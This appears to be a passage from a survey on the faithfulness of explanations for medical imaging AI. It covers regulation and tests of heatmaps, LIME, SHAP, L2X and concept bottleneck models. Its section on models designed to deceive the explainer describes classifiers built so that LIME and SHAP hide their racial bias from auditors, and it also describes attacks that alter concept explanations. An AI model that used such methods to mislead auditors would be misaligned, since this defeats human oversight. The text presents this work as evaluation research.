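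To support this, Cinà and colleagues point to the low success rate of drug trials. Between 2006 and 2015, roughly nine in ten drugs that entered development never won approval, although researchers usually had a theory of why they should work. This also counts against relying on plausibility, since models that pass a plausibility check may fail just as often.

A good average result can also hide failures in particular hospitals. Suppose developers test a model on 900 patients scanned with one brand of machine and 100 scanned with another. The model is right for 95% of the first group and 60% of the second, so its overall accuracy is 91.5%. A hospital that owns only the second brand would get a wrong answer for two patients in five.

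Changing the scanner does affect real models. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of models that judged how aggressive a prostate cancer was, using 5,478 MRI examinations from 13 European centres. When researchers tested the models on scans from a different manufacturer's machine or a different scanning protocol, the AUC fell by 0.05 on average. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen aggressive cancer higher than a randomly chosen less aggressive one.

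It took testing to discover this drop, and reporting results separately for each scanner would also reveal the failure in the invented example. The objection therefore applies more to relying on a single overall figure than to testing itself. Explanations might still suggest why performance fell, or reveal a shortcut before the model is used in a hospital where it fails.

Cinà and colleagues also reject the comparison with drugs. They point out that only specialists may operate radiography machines, because users need to understand something of how a complex device works to control its failures. This is a good reason to train doctors in a model's known weaknesses, but a weaker one for giving them an explanation with every prediction, since a radiographer doesn't need a new explanation of the machine for each patient.

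Testing helps least when a doctor disagrees with the model about a particular patient. Hatherley and colleagues discuss the reconciliation problem, which they take from Maya Krishnan: without knowing the model's reasons, a doctor cannot resolve such a disagreement rationally. Suppose the model outputs 0.9 for pneumonia, and tests have shown that 90% of patients with this score have the disease. The radiologist has an older X-ray that the model never received, and recognises from it that a hazy area in the new one is a scar. The radiologist should discount the score if it came from the haze, but the older X-ray gives no reason to do so if the score came from a fainter patch elsewhere, and the 90% figure doesn't show which area the model relied on.

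A trial could record who was right whenever doctors and the model disagreed, but that would produce another average, over many kinds of disagreement. A faithful explanation could settle this particular disagreement, but a heatmap that wrongly marked the haze would lead the radiologist to dismiss a correct warning.

### What US regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers some software that makes recommendations to health professionals, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets it. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaces one issued on 6 January.

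To avoid being classed as a medical device, software that advises health professionals must let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, and must not analyse medical images or signals such as the electrical trace of a heartbeat. A network that reads X-rays is therefore a device, however well it explains its output. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that drafts a diagnosis from a radiologist's findings, if it meets the other conditions, but the rules would apply if the same software analysed the image itself.

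For software that doesn't read images, the FDA's interpretation of "basis" includes much of what supporters of clinical testing ask for. The agency recommends a plain-language account of how developers built and validated the algorithm, what data they used and what the clinical studies found, so that professionals can judge how it might perform on their patients. It also recommends showing relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data, and says it helps to understand how the software applied its logic to that patient. These recommendations are not binding, and developers may satisfy the law in other ways.

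The law firm Covington noted in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that the FDA's 6 January version did not directly address how AI products could meet the conditions. The current version mentions AI techniques as one approach that a developer might summarise, but does not specify how much a doctor must understand about what a particular neural network did.

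Software for urgent decisions does not qualify for the exemption, because professionals would have too little time to review the basis for its recommendations and would be more likely to over-rely on it. Some researchers doubt that human review is much of a safeguard even in routine care. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in a *Lancet* article, summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), that time pressure and over-reliance often reduce human review to cursory approval.

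The guidance does not set out what evidence a developer must provide once software counts as a device. Babic and colleagues reported in 2021 that the FDA had cleared most AI devices through its 510(k) route. Under this route, the developer has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, usually without a clinical trial. Babic and colleagues think riskier devices need much more testing than this.

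### What EU regulators require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both explanation and performance. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The articles do not specify whether developers should use a self-explaining network, a post-hoc explainer or some other means.

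These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national systems for assessing products. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, and moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 as the deadline for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

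The duties for diagnostic software may also change before then. The amendment allows the European Commission to limit particular requirements where product-specific law already gives equivalent protection, and Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* lists medical devices among the areas where rules may overlap. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 still requires manufacturers to support their claims of safety and performance with a clinical evaluation.

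## Do post-hoc explanations report what the model computed?

LIME helped students distrust a classifier that detected snow by correctly showing which parts of the photographs the classifier used. Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately built in that flaw, so they knew what a faithful explanation should highlight. For an ordinary network, researchers have to test explanations indirectly. They change the network and check whether the explanation changes too, or delete the pixels that an explanation highlights and measure how much the network's predictions worsen.

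### Replacing the learned weights with random ones

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of a network trained on photographs with random numbers, one block at a time from the output, until nothing it had learned remained. A heatmap that looks the same before and after cannot depend on what the trained network computed.

Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed when the model's weights were randomized, and so did plain gradients, which show how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Guided Backpropagation failed the test. It also calculates gradients, but sets negative values to zero at each layer on the way back to the pixels. Its heatmap of a bird stayed the same after all 17 blocks had random weights. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed.

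In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. A network can memorise shuffled labels, but it does no better than chance on new images because there is no real relation between image and label to learn. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for such a network's answer.

With integrated gradients, the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks had random weights, but the positive and negative scores no longer matched the original ones. The outline remains because the method multiplies each pixel's average derivative by the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero whatever the network computes, so a white digit on a black background shows up even if the derivatives are random. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which outlines shapes without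 using any model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some heatmaps, so people cannot judge whether a heatmap is faithful to the model by looking at it.

Defenders of post-hoc explanation can reply that these failures are specific to particular methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that left the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP, responded to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions the test because its outcome depends on the images. When an image contains only one object, a heatmap has little else to highlight. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed modified tests in which each image contained several objects and the networks were trained to classify only one of them.

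Passing is weak evidence too, because a program that used the network's weights to generate random noise would produce a different picture for every network and pass.

### Deleting what the explanation highlights

If a heatmap marks the pixels that a network relied on, blanking them out should damage the prediction more than blanking out others. Defenders of heatmaps object that an image with blanked-out pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may fail simply because the image is unfamiliar.

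In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy a network loses because images with missing pixels differ from those it was trained on. Their network classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they blanked out a random 90% of the pixels. A new network trained on photographs with the same proportion of pixels missing reached 63.53%. So about 63 of the 76 points the first network lost came from the images being unfamiliar, and only 13 from the missing information.

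Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore includes retraining. For each explanation method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked ones with the average colour, and trained five new networks on the altered images. A good ranking should make accuracy fall sharply. They checked the procedure on artificial data with four informative features out of 16, using the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking wrongly looked good. With retraining, accuracy held up until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

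On three collections of photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking, and often did worse. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine the heatmaps of 15 noisy copies of an image, did far better than random, but ordinary SmoothGrad, which also averages over noisy copies, did not.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the explanations. They argue that if accuracy falls, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have carried the same information. *GANMEX* (2020) adds that the test reveals more about which features matter in the dataset than about any one model.

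A faithful explanation can therefore score poorly on ROAR. Suppose a pneumonia network relies on the hospital's marker, and its heatmaps correctly highlight the marker. After researchers blank out the marker on every film, a new network trained on those films can learn to use the haze in the lung instead. If it is nearly as accurate as the original, the heatmaps get a poor score.

The test also favours smooth heatmaps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM did well on CIFAR-10, while with integrated gradients, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. But smoothing another method's maps was enough to raise its score to about Grad-CAM's level. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so deleting scattered pixels leaves most of it behind, whereas deleting a solid patch removes it. *On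 Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias linked to blurriness in ROAR and a later variant, ROAD. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that several studies since ROAR have identified problems with filling in deleted pixels with a fixed value. The low scores of integrated gradients are a reason to doubt the method, but they don't prove that the network ignored the pixels the method highlighted.

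### Models designed to deceive the explainer

LIME and SHAP run a model on altered copies of a case, many of which look unlike any real case. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this difference to build classifiers that were heavily biased on real cases but whose explanations looked innocuous. One of their classifiers rated defendants in the COMPAS data purely by race, yet LIME did not rank race as the most important feature for any defendant in the test set, and SHAP did so for only a minority.

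How much this matters depends on who supplies the explanation and who receives it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, give the example of a bank that refuses a loan and would prefer an explanation the applicant cannot contest. They consider medical diagnosis partly cooperative, because a company that makes skin cancer detection software wants to help the doctors who use it. The same company may be less candid with a regulator deciding whether to approve the product.

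An honest developer faces a milder version of the problem. Ordinary training doesn't cover X-rays with grey patches, so a network's response to one may be arbitrary. A LIME explanation could describe that response accurately but give a radiologist little information about how the network handled the original image. Defenders who object that deletion tests use unfamiliar images must accept the same objection to explainers that delete parts of an image.

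### When attribution is no better than guessing

A better explainer might avoid the faults of particular methods, but some limits apply to a whole family of them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider someone who has an attribution for one case and wants to know how the model would respond if a particular feature changed somewhat. They prove that this person can do no better than guess if five conditions hold:

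1. The method is complete, so the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average output at the baseline.
2. The method is linear. If the model only adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
3. The baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the person is asking about.
4. The model comes from a rich class, which allows any behaviour near this case combined with simple behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.
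5. The person's way of reading the scores has to work for every model in the class.

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. To see why they can fail, suppose a network's output depends only on the brightness of the hospital's marker, from 0 to 1. The baseline marker is black (brightness 0), and the marker on this film has a brightness of 0.7. In network A, the output rises from 0.1 at brightness 0 to 0.5 at brightness 0.5 and then stays level. In network B, the output stays at 0.1 up to brightness 0.6 and then rises steadily to 0.9 at brightness 0.8.

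Both networks output 0.5 for this film and 0.1 for a black marker, so both methods give the marker a score of 0.4 in each network. Yet a change of 0.1 in brightness has no effect on A's output and moves B's to 0.1 or 0.9. The score cannot tell the two networks apart. The theorem extends this to models with many features:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity here is the worst-case probability of detecting that a model responds to the feature when it does, and specificity is the worst-case probability of correctly concluding that it doesn't respond when it doesn't. A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both. Any method of reading the scores that guarantees a sensitivity of 0.9 can guarantee a specificity of at most 0.1.

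The theorem has exceptions. These methods describe linear models correctly, and plain gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. A radiologist might also ask what would happen if the marker were black, a question the third condition leaves out. In the example, the output of both networks would fall by 0.4, as the score indicates. When features interact, the score can be wrong about this too, as it was for the patient with fever and cough.

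A worst-case result might matter little in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three collections of images. They trained ten networks on each and tested how well the explanations predicted whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image test was harsh because it treated each pixel as a separate feature, while a radiologist reads a heatmap by region.

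Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing a feature many times and recording the model's output. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a network's sensitivity to ten watermark pixels more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided that its output cannot change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The method resembles Babic and colleagues' suggestion that doctors should be able to vary the inputs. It is still post-hoc, so the theorem counts against summarising a model in one score per feature but not against studying it after training.

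*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When two features are strongly correlated, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, networks trained from different random starting points may rely on different ones. No ranking of features by importance can then reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order all at once. Retraining made the rankings unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. SHAP may still describe each model correctly, so the result is not evidence that SHAP is unfaithful. It is a reason not to treat one model's ranking as a fact about the outcome being predicted.

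### Explanations derived from the output

An explainer might also start from the prediction and find features that go with it. Some dependence on the output is desirable. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, require that two cases with the same explanation have the same prediction. SHAP always meets this requirement, because its values add up to the prediction minus a constant, whereas LIME does not. The requirement is weak, because an explainer that only repeated the prediction would also meet it.

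Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, call excessive dependence on the output explanatory inversion and measure it with a score:

inversion = √[(R² + (1 − F)²)/2]

R is the correlation between the change in a feature's attribution and the change in the output when only that feature is changed. F is the average effect of masking a feature, with more weight for features that have larger attributions. A score of 0 means no inversion and 1 means complete inversion.

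Tan and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and a method that masks one feature at a time. They found some inversion in every combination of method, model and data. For a small network that distinguished circles from squares, SHAP had an inversion score of 0.46. They then added a bright pixel to the corner of every test image that contained a square. No training image had such a pixel, so they expected a good explanation to ignore it. Several methods highlighted it anyway, and SHAP's score rose to 0.63.

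These figures are hard to interpret because even a perfect explanation can get a bad score. Suppose a model adds up ten features that each contribute 0.1, and the explainer assigns each of them exactly 0.1. Masking any one feature changes the output by 0.1, so F is 0.1, and the inversion score is 0.64 even if R is zero. R is also questionable as a measure of failure, since a feature's attribution often should change when its effect on the output changes. Tan and colleagues write that a higher R means less inversion, but in their formula and results a higher R is worse.

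The bright-pixel result is also inconclusive, because a network may respond to something absent from its training data, and highlighting the pixel would then be correct. The experiments on tabular data are more informative because the irrelevant features were already present during training, as random noise. When Tan and colleagues made one of these features correlate with the correct answer in the test data, SHAP's agreement with the truly relevant features fell modestly for one model, from 88.6% to 83.3%.

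Their remedy reduces the attributions that fluctuate when the input changes slightly. It lowered the inversion score in every case they report, but in four cases the misleading feature raised the score by more with the remedy than without it.

### Lesion overlap and faithfulness in medical images

Early tests of medical heatmaps mostly measured whether they marked the disease. In 2021, Arun and colleagues tested eight methods on chest X-rays with pneumonia or a collapsed lung. They measured how well the heatmaps located the abnormality, whether randomizing the model's weights changed them, and whether retrained networks produced similar ones. Every method failed at least one test. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared seven methods with radiologists who marked the same X-rays. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but all seven located disease less accurately than the radiologists, especially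 when the abnormality was small or had a complicated shape.

A heatmap's overlap with a lesion measures plausibility, not faithfulness. If a network relies on the hospital's marker, a faithful heatmap would highlight the marker rather than the disease. Of these tests, Arun and colleagues' randomisation test gives the most direct evidence of whether the heatmaps describe the network.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured faithfulness by deletion, using a network that classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They removed patches of each scan in the order given by the heatmap and recorded how quickly the network's confidence fell. They repeated the test with four ways of removing a patch: filling it with extreme black, extreme white or the darkest value in the scan, or using attention masking. Attention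 masking excludes the patch from the network's calculations instead of replacing it with an artificial colour. The table shows the average area under the confidence curve, where a lower number means a more faithful heatmap.

| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
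| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM beats a random order by only 0.008, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, looks slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's lead grows to 0.176, and HiResCAM is clearly better than random. A researcher who used only black patches might have concluded that none of these heatmaps was faithful. This supports the defenders' complaint about unfamiliar inputs, since the extreme black and white values were outside the brightness range of the test scans.

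Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of methods also depends on how the patches are removed. The evidence for this is weaker at the top of the table, where the confidence intervals of Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout overlap in every column. The network was also right for only 57% of the test scans. A heatmap can be faithful to a poor model, so this doesn't invalidate the test, but the ranking may differ for a better model.

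The study also shows that an explanation's appearance can be a poor guide to its faithfulness. In a scan with a malignant lesion, all the methods that explain a particular diagnosis highlighted the lesion, but their deletion scores differed substantially. A radiologist who judged the methods by whether they marked the lesion would have had little reason to prefer the more faithful ones. In scans without a lesion, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had similar scores but produced noticeably different pictures.

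## Do built-in explanations report what the model computed?

In the stricter self-explaining designs, the prediction depends on the explanation, so nobody has to probe the finished model to find out which inputs it used. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that such explanations should not be assumed faithful without tests, and tests have found faults in SENN, concept bottleneck models, prototype networks and networks that select evidence.

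### Selecting evidence and predicting from it

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built an early select-then-predict network for text. A generator reads a review and decides which words to keep. An encoder, which receives only those words, predicts the reviewer's rating. For a review x with true rating y, training minimises the average of

cost = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

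where z records whether the generator kept each word (1) or dropped it (0). The first term penalises wrong ratings, and the second counts the words kept. The last term counts the switches between keeping and dropping, which favours phrases over scattered words. Keeping three neighbouring words in the middle of a review takes two switches, while keeping three isolated words takes six.

Lei and colleagues trained the network on beer reviews without labels showing which words mattered. They tested it on about 1,000 reviews in which people had labelled each sentence by topic. To predict the rating for appearance, the generator kept 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those came from sentences about appearance. For a network with attention weights, the figure was 80.6%. This is good evidence that the selections were plausible, though not that they were faithful.

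*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, which works in much the same way and is designed to explain an existing model. A selector picks a fixed number of features for each case, and a second network is trained alongside it to reproduce the model's output from those features alone. The selector can then explain a new case in one pass, whereas LIME and Kernel SHAP run the original model thousands of times. INVASE (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) penalizes each selected feature instead of fixing the number.

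L2X is a post-hoc explainer when it learns from a finished model's outputs. If it learns from the true labels instead, the selector and the predictor together form a select-then-predict network. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write the joint objective for such methods as

maximise E[log q(y | m(x, s)) − λR(s)]

Here s is the set of selected features, and m(x, s) is the input x with all other features hidden. Training raises the log of the probability that the predictor q assigns to the correct label y. The penalty R(s) grows with the number of selected features. L2X replaces this penalty with a hard limit on that number.

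### Recognising a digit from one pixel

Jethani and colleagues trained L2X to classify handwritten digits, with a selector that sees the whole image and chooses a single pixel to show the predictor. The predictor was right 96.0% of the time, though no single pixel's brightness can identify a digit that well. The selector had classified the digit itself and passed the answer to the predictor through its choice of pixel. This failure is called encoding, and Azzolin and colleagues later demonstrated it in graph networks.

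A smaller example shows why the training objective rewards a selector for encoding the label in its choice of pixels. Suppose each image has ten pixels and shows a digit from 0 to 9. The selector recognises the digit, then keeps only pixel 1 for a 0, pixel 2 for a 1, and so on. The predictor learns that if only pixel 4 is visible, the digit is a 3, whatever the pixel's brightness. The selector can keep any one of the ten pixels or none, so it has 11 possible messages (log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits), which is enough to identify one of ten digits (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits).

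With a penalty of λ = 0.1 per pixel, this code scores −0.1, because it selects one pixel and the predictor gives the right digit a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0. Suppose a selector that does not use the code needs four pixels for the predictor to reach the same probability. It scores −0.4, so training favors the code. Jethani and colleagues prove more generally that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution never selects more than one feature per case.

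A code can also carry probabilities, which matters because diagnoses are rarely certain. An image from the digit collection has 784 pixels, so there are 307,721 ways to keep at most two of them, and each could stand for a different set of probabilities. The predictor would look up the probabilities from which pixels were kept, without using their values.

The proof describes the best solution, which training may not find. INVASE kept much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attributed to poor optimisation. They limited L2X to one pixel because that was the smallest number that kept accuracy within 5% of an unrestricted network's. Their result shows that L2X can encode its prediction, but not how much it would do so if allowed more pixels.

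### Features that decide which evidence matters

The same objective leads to a less obvious omission, that of inputs that determine which other inputs are informative. Jethani and colleagues call these control flow features. In their example, a model predicts whether a patient with chest pain will die. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, images of the heart are informative. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more useful.

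A jointly trained selector can use the troponin value to decide whether to keep only the heart images or only the X-ray. The type of image then determines which rule the predictor applies, so including troponin would add to the penalty without improving the prediction. The doctor would see a heart scan and no sign that a blood test had led the model to it. Jethani and colleagues prove that this solution scores better on the objective than one that also includes troponin whenever each branch uses a distinct set of features.

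One test used artificial data with 11 features, in which the sign of one feature determined which group of the others set the label. That feature mattered in every case, but L2X included it in its explanations in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%.

### Taking away the code

Encoding works because the predictor learns from the selector's choices. EVAL-X, the test that Jethani and colleagues propose, uses a separate evaluator trained on random selections:

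maximise E[log q(y | m(x, r))]

where r keeps each feature with probability 0.5, regardless of what the image shows. The positions of the visible pixels then carry no information about the digit, and the evaluator has to learn from their content. ROAR, the deletion test of Hooker and colleagues, retrains a network on images altered according to the explanations, so the new network could learn the code along with everything else.

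REAL-X builds the same idea into training. It trains its predictor only on random selections of features, and trains its selector to pick a few features from which that predictor can get the right answer. The table shows the results on handwritten digits. BASE-X is a control that optimises its selections as REAL-X does but trains the predictor and selector jointly.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
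|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The pixels L2X selected identified the digit little better than guessing among ten. BASE-X indicated some 1s and 7s by selecting very few pixels or none, which suggests that joint training caused the problem rather than some detail of L2X. On the artificial data, REAL-X always selected the deciding feature, but irrelevant features made up to 10.7% of its selections, compared with 3.1% for INVASE.

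EVAL-X's low scores may exaggerate the problem. Its evaluator trains on images with about half of the 784 pixels visible, so an image with a single visible pixel is unlike its training data. On the data with 11 features, Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate models trained on every possible subset of features and found only small differences. That result is little evidence of how well EVAL-X handles very small selections from images. L2X's 11.4% is still believable, because one pixel could not support anything close to 96% accuracy.

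Their medical test used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. An unrestricted network classified 78.0% correctly. With selected patches, L2X reached 75.0% and BASE-X 74.3%, but their accuracy fell to 54.0% and 51.7% under EVAL-X, close to chance. REAL-X did better under EVAL-X than any of the other methods.

Two radiologists then looked at 50 of the X-rays, each with the four methods' selections in random order, and ranked the methods by whether the visible patches were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had the best average rank (1.08), followed by BASE-X (2.29), INVASE (2.85) and L2X (3.57). Radiologists diagnose the condition by comparing the heart's width with the chest's, and REAL-X tended to select the heart's margins. The ranking alone would only show that REAL-X's explanations are plausible, but together with the EVAL-X results it gives some reason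 to think that the visible patches informed the prediction.

### What counts as encoding

Critics could point to examples of encoding before anyone had defined it. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, supply a definition. An explanation encodes if the fact that it chose certain features says something about the label that the values of those features do not:

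P(y | x_v, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v)

Here x_v stands for the values of the features shown, and E_v = 1 means that the explanation method selected those features. If the two sides are always equal, a reader who looks only at the values loses no information.

One of their examples uses three coin flips, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. When c is 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9. When c is 0, it equals b with the same probability. The explanation shows a if c is 1 and b if c is 0, and never shows c. Someone who knows only that a is 1 should give the label 1 a probability of 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. Someone who also knows that a was selected for the explanation should say 0.9, because a is selected only when c is 1. Troponin has the same role as c in the chest pain example.

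ROAR gives this explanation its best possible score, because once the displayed flip is removed, the other two flips carry no information about the label. EVAL-X does better in theory, since Puli and colleagues prove that it always gives its highest score to an explanation that doesn't encode, provided there is no limit on how many features the explanation may show. With a limit of one feature, however, EVAL-X prefers the encoding explanation. Its average log-probability is −0.44 (higher is better), compared with −0.61 for an explanation that always shows a and −0.69 for one that always shows c. REAL-X trains its selector against the same kind of predictor and penalises each selected feature, so it may have the same weakness on messier data.

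To correct this, Puli and colleagues measure how much information the choice of features carries about the label once the values of the chosen features are known. In the coin example, this is about 0.15 bits for the encoding explanation and zero for one that always shows the same flip. They use this measure in a new score, STRIPE-X, and prove that it ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. With STRIPE-X, they also found encoding in explanations that a large language model wrote for film reviews.

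Encoding is harder to notice in text than in images because the chosen words can look relevant. In the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great," a selector could use "not great" to classify the review as negative, then show only "terrible". That word predicts a negative review well, but here it describes the reviewer's day. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) tested explanations that used nothing from the model except its predicted label and showed words that tend to go with that label. With ten words per film review, EVAL-X's evaluator reached 83.7% accuracy, high enough for the explanations to escape detection. So a good EVAL-X score rules out an arbitrary code like L2X's, but not words chosen to fit an answer the model had already reached.

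### Changing the explanation but not the answer

SENN doesn't select inputs, and its final sum is exact, so it has no obvious way to hide a prediction in the choice of what to show. Its weak point is the concept encoder h, which turns the image into concept scores. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash attacked it directly. They took an image x of a 9 and a target image x_t of a 2, and searched for a slightly altered image x* that minimised

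‖h(x*) − h(x_t)‖ + λL(f(x*), y)

The first term pulls the concept scores towards those of the 2, and the second keeps the predicted label at 9. The altered image still looked like a 9 to people, and SENN still classified it as a 9, but its 12 concept scores now resembled those of a 2. Across the test images, the altered scores were usually closer to those of some different digit than the scores of ordinary images of the same digit are to each other.

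SENN's stability condition only limits how much the coefficients change relative to the concept scores, so a jump in the scores makes the condition easier to meet. In the attack, the coefficients hardly moved. Zheng and colleagues suggest training on such altered images or adding a similar stability condition for h.

Under the attack, SENN still multiplied the altered scores by its coefficients and added them up, so its explanation was correct about the last step. The attack is therefore not quite evidence that SENN's explanations are unfaithful, but it did break the link between a score and its meaning. If a concept seems to stand for the curved base of a 2, but a 9 can score highly on it, a person who reads the explanation will misunderstand what the network found in the image. The result also weakens the stability test of faithfulness, which assumes that a network handles similar images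 in similar ways.

An attacker with access to the model is an unlikely threat in most hospitals. Each pixel could also change by up to 0.3, which is a lot on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The experiment did not measure how often ordinary noise has the same effect.

Zheng and colleagues used a similar attack on the early prototype network of Li and colleagues, whose coefficients are perfectly stable because they are the same for every image. For one image of a 2, the attack increased the distances to the network's two prototypes of a 2 from 0.23 and 0.34 to 1.29 and 1.12. The network still classified the image as a 2, even though the most similar prototype in its explanation was now a 0, at a distance of 0.94.

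ProtoPNet, which compares patches instead of whole images, has a similar weakness. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2021 that specially crafted noise and ordinary JPEG compression artefacts could both distort its comparisons. Compression matters more for medicine because it happens without an attacker. If one hospital compresses its scans and another doesn't, a prototype network might match two patches because of how the hospitals saved the files, while a radiologist looking at the display compares the tissue.

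### Concept leakage

Concept bottleneck models name each score in advance, but a score can carry information its name doesn't describe. Suppose a network estimates the probability of spiculation, and its final layer multiplies that estimate by 8. Every nodule in a group has spikes, but the network gives 0.95 when the hospital's marker is in the corner of the scan and 0.75 when it isn't. A radiologist would read both numbers as "spikes present". After the multiplication they differ by 1.6, enough to raise the probability of cancer from 0.50 to 0.83. This increase would appear in the explanation as an effect of spiculation, although the marker caused it.

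Joint training encourages leakage because it rewards any adjustment of the concept scores that improves the diagnosis. Mahinpei and colleagues described the mechanism in 2021 and found that the obvious remedies did not fully work. In the same year, Margeloiu and colleagues applied post-hoc explainers to concept bottleneck models and found that the concept scores did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. This evidence depends on the reliability of the explainers, which have considerable faults. One of Koh and colleagues' knee models shows a more direct sign of leakage, since its error rose slightly when it was given the true concept values. Those values should help a model that uses each score as a measure of the concept it is named after.

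Converting each score to yes or no would remove the difference between 0.95 and 0.75, but it would also discard real uncertainty and can lower accuracy. Havasi and colleagues argued in 2022 that models leak partly because their concepts are incomplete. If the list leaves out something that matters for the diagnosis, the network will encode it in the scores for the listed concepts. They gave the missing information a separate channel and let the model represent dependencies between concepts. A doctor can then trust the named concepts more, but the extra channel is unlabeled, so no one can check what it represents.

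### Random concepts with high accuracy

Newer work has tested whether a network needs meaningful concepts to predict well. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model freezes a trained image network and learns to convert its internal activations into concept scores. A new final classifier predicts from those scores. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the learned concepts with random mixtures of the activations. Accuracy on a standard set of photographs rose with the number of random concepts, until it was only marginally below that of models with real concepts.

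Simple algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose a network has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and someone defines two meaningless concepts:

c₁ = a₁ + 2a₂ and c₂ = 3a₁ − a₂

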